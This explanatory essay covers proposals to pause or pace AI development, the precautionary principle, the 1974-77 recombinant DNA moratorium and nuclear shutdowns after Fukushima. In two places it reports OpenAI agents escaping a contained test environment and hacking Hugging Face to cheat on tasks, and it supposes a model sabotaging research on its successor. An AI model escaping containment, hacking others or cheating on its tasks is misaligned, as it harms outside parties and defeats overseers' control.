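# Precaution, Public Fear and Moratoria as Limits on the Pace of AI Development

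## What limiting the pace of AI means

Limits on the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) are rules or agreements that slow, suspend or forbid the building or use of AI systems. Supporters want them because nobody can yet show that the most capable systems are safe, or because the public has not agreed to live with them. Opponents argue that delay holds back medical advances that could save lives, that it lets less careful rivals take the lead, or that nobody can enforce the limits. Similar disputes arose in the 1970s, when biologists postponed certain gene-splicing experiments, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when several governments turned against nuclear power.

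People often use one word, "pause", for demands that differ in what they would stop, for how long, and on whose authority.

### Development and deployment

Development is the research, the gathering of data and computing power, and the training that produce a new model. In training, computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. Deployment means putting a finished model into use. Most people encounter AI when a company releases a chatbot or sells access to a model. But a company can also deploy a model to its own staff before releasing it, and staff at AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next model. A law that restricted only public releases would still allow this internal use.

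A model can also cause harm while it is still being tested. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on tasks OpenAI had set them, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

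### Pause, moratorium, prohibition and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a given size, with an end date or an end condition. The signers of an open letter in March 2023 wanted a six-month pause in training the largest systems. A moratorium, such as the biologists' halt of 1974, is a pause that a profession agrees on or that an authority imposes on everyone in its jurisdiction. A prohibition has no end date and stays in force until stated conditions are met, or permanently.

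A restriction's lifting condition is what must be true before the restriction ends, and it can matter more than the restriction's name. A stop "for six months" ends even if no one has learned anything by then. If a pause is set to last "until scientists agree that the technology is safe" and they never agree, it may become permanent, which makes it a prohibition in practice.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized the term. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them reliably do what people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would check that they had done so. The "frontier" is the set of models at or near the highest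 capability reached so far.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published that November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed. It argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

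Much of this disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China, so no country can gain enough time by acting alone. Martin describes a more fatalistic belief, widespread in the industry, that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented, which would make an indefinite pause impractical. This argument counts against a prohibition, but much less against a six-month stop.

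### Where a brake can go

AI development can be limited at several points between the chip factory and the user, and different people control those points.

| Point | What a brake there does | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limits how much computing power a buyer can assemble | National governments, through export controls; the few firms that design and make advanced chips |
| Data centers | Slows the growth of computing power in one place | Local, state and national authorities that grant permits; electricity utilities |
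| Training runs | Delays a new model or keeps it smaller | The company; a government where the law gives it that power |
| Use inside the company | Keeps a finished model from helping to build its successor | The company; a government where the law gives it that power |
| Public release | Makes customers wait, while the company may go on using the model | The company; regulators with authority over the product |
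| Use by particular groups | Keeps AI from, say, pupils or the residents of one country | Schools, employers, professional bodies, data-protection authorities |

Limits near the top of the table affect many kinds of work at once, since the same chips serve medical research and weapons research. They can also apply to some people and not others. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to keep its export controls on China even while it seeks Chinese cooperation on safety. Those controls slow a rival more than they slow AI as a whole. Many more institutions can impose the limits near the bottom, but development continues without those institutions.

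Most of the new proposals target the middle rows, where governments have been weakest. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block internal training and internal use as well as commercial release. Lifland supports this but warns that officials would have to make contested judgment calls because the science of AI risk assessment is so immature.

Any rule about training also needs something to measure. A compute threshold is a legal limit based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested adding pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each company would promise not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a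 set milestone. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when it picks up skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

How much a pause delays AI progress depends heavily on what is paused, as well as on how long the pause lasts. Lifland reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress for a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a markedly better model to improve future ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. But delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous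 capabilities by only two or three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI can speed up its own development.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Most arguments for slowing AI development appeal, openly or not, to the precautionary principle, a family of rules about how to act when a serious harm is possible but unproven. Its best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Principle 15 bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

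Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met in Wisconsin in January 1998 went further in their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, with no mention of seriousness or cost. The statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, rather than on the public. For AI, the burden of proof determines whether developers must show that a system is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous.

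The strength of the precautionary principle depends on what the proponent of an activity has to prove, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He quotes a demanding version from the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that risky activities should wait "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Sunstein also uses the legal scholar Richard Stewart's list of four versions. Under the weakest, uncertainty does not bar regulation. The second requires a margin of safety, which keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Under the third, whoever runs an uncertain but potentially very harmful activity must use the best available technology to contain it, unless they can show that it poses no appreciable risk. The strongest forbids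 the activity unless they can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

Suppose an AI company has trained a model and wants it to design and run experiments for its successor. Testers have found no sign that the model would sabotage the work, but they cannot rule it out. A regulator who follows the Rio wording must not dismiss the risk just because it is unproven, and looks for cost-effective safeguards. These might include close monitoring, a 60-day wait, and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access. The work then goes ahead. A regulator who follows the demanding reading of Wingspread asks the company to show that the model will do no serious damage. The company cannot show this with today's methods, so the model stays idle until the methods improve. The two regulators have the same evidence but disagree about whether a lack of proof that the model is safe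 should stop the work.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak form as close to a truism, useful mainly against interest groups that demand certainty before any regulation. He rejects the strong form because he thinks it gives no direction, not because it is too cautious. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids both an activity and its regulation.

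Sunstein gives two reasons why precautions are themselves risky. First, they can take away benefits. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Second, they can push people toward harmful substitutes. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and tight limits on arsenic in tap water may raise its price and drive households to private wells with more arsenic in them. He argues that the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, partly through habits of mind such as loss aversion (minding a loss more than missing an equal gain) and neglect of probabilities.

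The objection applies well to AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also fears that if democracies hold back, authoritarian states will build the technology first. Applied evenly, the strong principle would therefore forbid both the next training run and a ban on it, because either might end in disaster.

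### Limiting the principle to catastrophe

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by narrowing it. He starts from a choice that Sunstein recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody can say how likely each outcome is. Most people would take B, following the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

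Gardiner applies this rule only when there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He adapts these conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds that the threat must be realistic. These limits remove much of the paralysis, because a modest loss on one side no longer offsets a catastrophe on the other.

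In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime case for maximin because its future is uncertain and many experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. But he also maintains that experts can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of each step toward disaster. As such estimates improve, the case for maximin weakens, because maximin ignores probabilities.

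The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein objects that if a precaution sacrifices almost nothing, the advice to take it is trivial, and that real disputes are seldom like that. He writes that removing the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The objection is strongest against a prohibition, which gives up those gains for as long as it lasts. A pause of a few months gives up a few months of them, which is still a significant loss if the gains include cures.

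Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, also finds Gardiner's version close to trivial. As he summarizes it, that version also requires the precaution to be sure to avert the catastrophe, and a pause by one company or one country would plainly fail that requirement. Steel answers the paralysis objection by appealing to proportionality, without confining the principle to catastrophes. He divides proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it, and efficiency requires choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the first test.

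If a ban in one country might let a reckless rival build the dangerous system first, the rule "forbid whatever might cause a catastrophe" forbids the ban too, so the ban fails Steel's consistency test. A rule that requires some scientific evidence of danger might support a waiting period on internal use, provided there is evidence that the model is dangerous and no comparably strong evidence that waiting is. Under Steel's tests, the dispute is therefore about evidence, including evidence about what rivals would do, rather than principle.

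Sunstein's later position is not far from this. He grants that maximin can be reasonable when probabilities are unknown. He asks how bad the worst case is compared with the other outcomes, and what people lose by guarding against it. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, banning it to avoid the loss would be foolish. He finds maximin far more attractive when the possible loss is human extinction, but what people would lose by guarding against it still matters, and for AI that loss is unusually large.

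### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

AI now does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In September Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, by the company's own measure and count (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on its staff's 11-week study of Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate of the pace is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops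 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the acceleration from continuing over the next year. By the time it reported, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown.

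## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 to 1977

People who want to pause AI often point to the biologists who, in 1974, put off certain experiments that combined genes from different species. The signers of the 2023 letter asking for a six-month AI pause cited past restraint of this kind. The biologists' moratorium lasted about seven months and ended with safety rules that let most of the work resume. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then imposed its own moratorium and asked a panel of residents what to do next.

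### The experiments the biologists deferred

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 researchers in California found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA leaving "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Researchers could now join a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Bacteria carrying the plasmid would copy the gene as they multiplied. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which also lives in the human gut.

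*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the worry to a single planned experiment. Fredrickson headed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later controversy. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and his group considered putting the hybrid into E. coli. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumor virus in a gut bacterium. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference how easily scientists could join DNA from different sources using the enzyme EcoRI. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg.

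In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The paper asked scientists to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but not to defer such work. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

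"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter that asked scientists to defer certain experiments, acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Biologists could meet the second condition without proving that the molecules were harmless.

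### Why laboratories complied

Berg's committee could not punish anyone for breaking the moratorium. Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The signers were leaders of the field, and some were giving up their own work. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method together, both signed. The halt covered a narrow set of experiments, and a meeting within months would review it. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, Grace (2015) also lists the size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter. Cheating would have brought little reward, because biologists earned credit by publishing results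 that others could check, and nobody could claim a discovery from a forbidden experiment without revealing it.

Self-interest also played a part. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that scientists feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology.

### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the news media. Most were molecular biologists. Berg chose the final guest list, and the journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

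The participants disagreed sharply. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted stricter conditions for work with animal viruses than the rest of his panel did. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, helped the others agree by promoting biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. One group designed a safer virus on paper overnight.

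On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the scientists' rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson, opposed the full provisional statement.

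The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, and it defines four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
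| Low | Joining DNA from cold-blooded animals to bacterial DNA | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened bacteria or viruses |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

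Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The biologists ended the moratorium because they thought they could contain the molecules, though they still did not know how dangerous the molecules were. The day after the conference, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, with physical containment levels from P1, the least strict, to P4. Laboratories had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, so what had been a voluntary agreement among scientists became binding for most American academic research.

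### Cambridge's moratorium

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, and some of its own biologists objected. A local newspaper put the dispute on its cover in June 1976. The article reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the parking shortage.

Vellucci readily appealed to fear. Time's *DOOMSDAY* (1977) quoted him as saying, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces his more ordinary concerns. Vellucci suspected that his father had died of a disease contracted at work in Cambridge. At the hearings he recalled millions of dead fish in the Charles River and asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. Massachusetts law gave cities broad powers over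 threats to public health, regardless of what scientists or the NIH had agreed.

On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Scheffler instead describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The narrower account is more likely to be right, because Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wanted a wider ban and complained at the time that lower-level experiments were continuing.

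The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In the City of Cambridge's letter of August 1976, Sullivan explained that he had not appointed scientists because they disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because he expected them to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a hospital board's secretary and a doctor specializing in infectious diseases. They could hire consultants, question the universities' safety committees and inspect laboratory plans.

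The board acted as a kind of citizens' court and required researchers to prove "beyond all reasonable doubt" that their work was safe for the city. In January 1977 it still recommended allowing P3 work under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules. Dalton reported in the *Harvard Crimson* article *DNA, Eventually* that the most important of these rules required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain of E. coli that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, called this one more precaution at little trouble to the researcher. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the combination strict enough for P4 experiments, but he praised the report, as did George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research.

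Vellucci sought a 90-day extension of the moratorium but got only 30 days. In February the council overrode him and allowed the work to resume, about seven months after it had voted for a three-month moratorium. The new ordinance banned P4 research and created a permanent city committee to supervise the universities. It also required safety training for workers and, according to the National Library of Medicine, seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees.

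### How the rules loosened, and what the delay cost

Evidence gathered after Asilomar made the original fears look exaggerated. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, experts concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Other work showed that recombinant organisms usually compete poorly with natural ones, and that DNA often moves between species in nature. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but Congress passed no such law. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work.

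The evidence about the delay's effects is mostly anecdotal. The 30-day extension did not affect Harvard, because its P3 laboratory was still months from completion, but MIT had laboratories ready. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped to organize Asilomar, complained that Cambridge forbade work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT or in New York, and Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays under the city's rules, took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. These accounts show that some scientists lost time, but not how much later any medicine arrived.

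Biologists had already argued about lives lost to caution. In 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses, Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. Watson answered that the dead might be people with no connection to the experiments.

The Cambridge rules turned out to have advantages for industry. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site near MIT and Harvard. Its managers knew that Cambridge was stricter than its neighbors, but they valued the fact that the city had already fought over the issue and settled on rules. Biogen accepted health monitoring and annual inspections, and objected only to a full permit review every year, which could have closed a plant after the company had spent millions on it. The Genetics Institute, a rival company, first tried neighboring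 Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents protested and officials considered a ban. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler argues that such rules helped keep the industry there, partly because lenders wanted assurance that public opposition would not stop a project. The rules were also useful for marketing. In 2009 the state's biotechnology association began rating towns from "bronze" to "platinum", and the clearest way to earn platinum was to copy Cambridge's ordinance.

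### What Asilomar left out

Critics object that the scientists at Asilomar decided a public question among themselves. Members of Science for the People made this objection in an open letter to the conference and called for extending the moratorium until the public could take part. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it.

The organizers had also limited the discussion to laboratory safety. They excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses, although *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* treats biological weapons as one of the most significant aspects of the meeting. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained the same year that the conference had not explicitly considered wider social or ethical implications, in a passage quoted by Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors genetic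 engineering. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that governing themselves may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually creates distrust.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since the participants were still arguing about containment levels at lunchtime on the last day. Cambridge is better evidence for the critics. Its lay panel mastered a technical subject and reached a decision close to the NIH's, which suggests that scientists had exaggerated the danger of letting the public take part. But the panel also kept its question narrow, treating the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering as outside its task.

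### Does the precedent transfer to AI?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that controls need not prevent progress, since decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. That record shows that a science can flourish after a moratorium ends. It is weak evidence that the moratorium prevented a disaster, because the hazard proved much smaller than the biologists had feared.

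Other comparisons concern whether AI companies could stop together. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes the slowdown some AI leaders want as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the number of participants, since only a handful of companies train frontier models, while Asilomar drew scientists from 13 countries. Biologists had to publish to benefit from an experiment, but an AI company can train a model in private and use it to build the next one. A pause among companies therefore needs inspection, which the biologists' pause did not.

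In 2015 Grace judged that concern about recombinant DNA had stronger support from leading biologists than concern about AI had from leading AI researchers. That difference has narrowed now that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for a slowdown.

Containment is a more serious difference. A weakened bacterium could still copy the gene a researcher wanted to study, so the safeguard barely limited the research. With a frontier model, the abilities that make it useful, such as writing code and finding flaws in software, can also make it dangerous, so weakening it removes much of the reason to build it. Physical containment could fail even for bacteria. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered E. coli down a sink, which alarmed the city, though the company said the bacteria were not dangerous. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in 2026 went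 on to hack another company.

Recombinant DNA research and AI development also differ in their commercial uses and funding. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, although employees of companies such as Merck and General Electric attended the Asilomar conference. Most American laboratories depended on NIH grants, which the agency could withhold to enforce its rules. AI companies rely on investors and customers, so no single public funder has that power over them.

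Biotechnology companies were also outside the NIH's reach, and they soon accounted for nearly all use of recombinant DNA. Cities in the Boston area used their public health powers to regulate these companies, because the companies needed local buildings, permits and sewers. AI companies also need local land and electricity, and some local governments have begun to impose moratoria on data centers.

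## Nuclear power after Fukushima and the use of fear as a guide

Fear of nuclear power closed whole fleets of reactors for years, while fear of gene splicing had delayed a few Cambridge laboratories by only months. Economists have estimated how many people died as a result of the reactor closures. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactor cores melted. Within 14 months Japan had stopped all its reactors. Germany, where no accident had happened, decided to close its reactors permanently.

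### The shutdowns in Japan and Germany

Before the accident, Japan got about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. The government first shut the reactors in areas at high risk of earthquakes, then suspended the others as public concern grew, and by May 2012 none was running, according to *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023). Japan did not ban nuclear power. A reactor could restart once it met a new regulator's stricter safety rules and, by custom, once local authorities agreed.

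These conditions for restarting reactors have taken years to meet. Of the 54 reactors Japan had in early 2011, operators had restarted only 15 by October 2026, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (Nippon.com, 2026). The fifteenth was No. 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Its cooling pools will be full of spent fuel in five years, and Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). The restart of No. 7 will be delayed by more than a year because the operator is behind schedule on a required counterterrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

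Germany had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s. After 1998 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later moved the final closure into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, about 250,000 people joined protests across Germany, according to the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). The government almost immediately imposed a moratorium, suspending the extensions and taking eight older reactors offline for testing. By the end of May, less than three months later, it had decided to keep those eight closed permanently and to close the other nine by 2022.

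Germany's last three nuclear plants closed in 2023. In March 2026, the far-right party AfD proposed restarting nuclear power, and veterans of the antinuclear movement firmly opposed the idea, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026).

Germany's reactors were no more dangerous in April 2011 than in February, but Fukushima was new evidence that a rich country with skilled engineers could lose control of several reactors at once. A reasonable person might have raised their estimate of the risk, so the German reaction was not necessarily pure emotion. Studies of the shutdowns' consequences are relevant to how far that estimate should have risen.

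### Deaths from cold and heat in Japan

Japanese utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which cost more, and raised their prices. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, used these differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity use and deaths at a given temperature. They found that people used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects health.

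The three economists had circulated an earlier version in 2019 under the title *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. It estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of Japan's population. It also cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. The economists concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The published article has a milder title and presents its findings more cautiously.

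The comparison with the accident is striking, but it does not settle whether Japan was right to stop its reactors, because the people who died in the evacuation would have died whatever the government did next. The answer depends on how many people further accidents would have killed had the reactors kept running under the old rules, which cannot be estimated from the price data.

He and Tanaka raise a different problem. They find that prices explain only about 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and that most of it came from a government campaign to save power. Officials set regional savings targets, such as 15 percent around Tokyo in the summer of 2011, but set none for Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. They urged households to use fans, or to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. Compliance was voluntary, but in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas the average setting rose from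 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

He and Tanaka compared how deaths responded to temperature in regions with high and low targets. They estimate nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning in extreme heat. Neidell and colleagues found no such effect from higher prices in summer. The two results are compatible because Neidell and colleagues measured only the effect of higher prices, while He and Tanaka measured the effect of the whole campaign.

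The larger figure therefore partly reflects the campaign rather than the reactor closures. Officials could have kept the reactors closed and still told elderly people to leave their air conditioners on. Part of the 2011 power shortage around Tokyo also came from earthquake and tsunami damage to power stations, which a different nuclear policy would not have repaired.

### Air pollution in Germany

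Germany had enough electricity, so the harm there came from the fuel that replaced nuclear power. To measure it, Jarvis and colleagues estimated what German power stations would have done if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission network. The model predicted each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions gave the effect of the closures on pollution, prices and trade.

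Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the increased risk of death from air pollution. They concluded that the closures could look worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident would be. The estimates use data from 2010 to 2019 (Deschenes, *Out of phase*, 2022).

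Press reports often give higher figures from the 2020 working paper. For example, the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported a cost of $12.2 billion a year. The published range replaces that cost estimate.

Other estimates differ widely. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths to the closures since 2011. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, gives 24,000 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). All these totals depend on assumptions about which plants would have run less if the reactors had stayed open, and how many people a given amount of soot kills.

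Germany's coal output stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2017, while its renewable power capacity more than doubled. The harm came from coal plants that kept running when wind, solar and nuclear power together could have displaced them. Germany could have closed coal plants before reactors, so the deaths resulted from the order of the closures as well as from fear of radiation.

Deschenes acknowledges that the benefits of closing the reactors are much harder to measure than the costs. The benefits are avoided accidents and less waste to store. According to the working paper, even the largest available estimates of these benefits fell far short of the costs. But such estimates put a price on lives and land, and leave out whether the people near a reactor accepted the risk. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of German residents supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that many of them may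 not have known what it cost, because a reactor accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

### Why some risks frighten people more than others

The psychologist Paul Slovic has spent decades studying why the public and experts rank dangers differently. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first. Experts put it twentieth and ranked medical X-rays far higher than either group did.

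Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) traces these differences to two clusters of qualities. One is dread, which is strongest when a hazard seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and endangers people who do not benefit from it. The other is unfamiliarity, which applies to hazards that are new, invisible, slow to cause harm or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year much more closely.

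Jarvis and colleagues cite Slovic's work as evidence that the average person greatly overestimates the likelihood and death toll of a nuclear accident. But in the 1979 results, the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all 30 items in an ordinary year. They still ranked it the most dangerous because they had a disastrous year in mind, so correcting their estimates for ordinary years would not have changed their ranking.

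Cass Sunstein, who objects to the strong precautionary principle, thinks this kind of attention to disaster often goes wrong. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people react to how bad it is and barely notice how likely it is. He draws on an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or the loss of $20.

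| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 | $7 |
| 99 percent | $18 | $10 |

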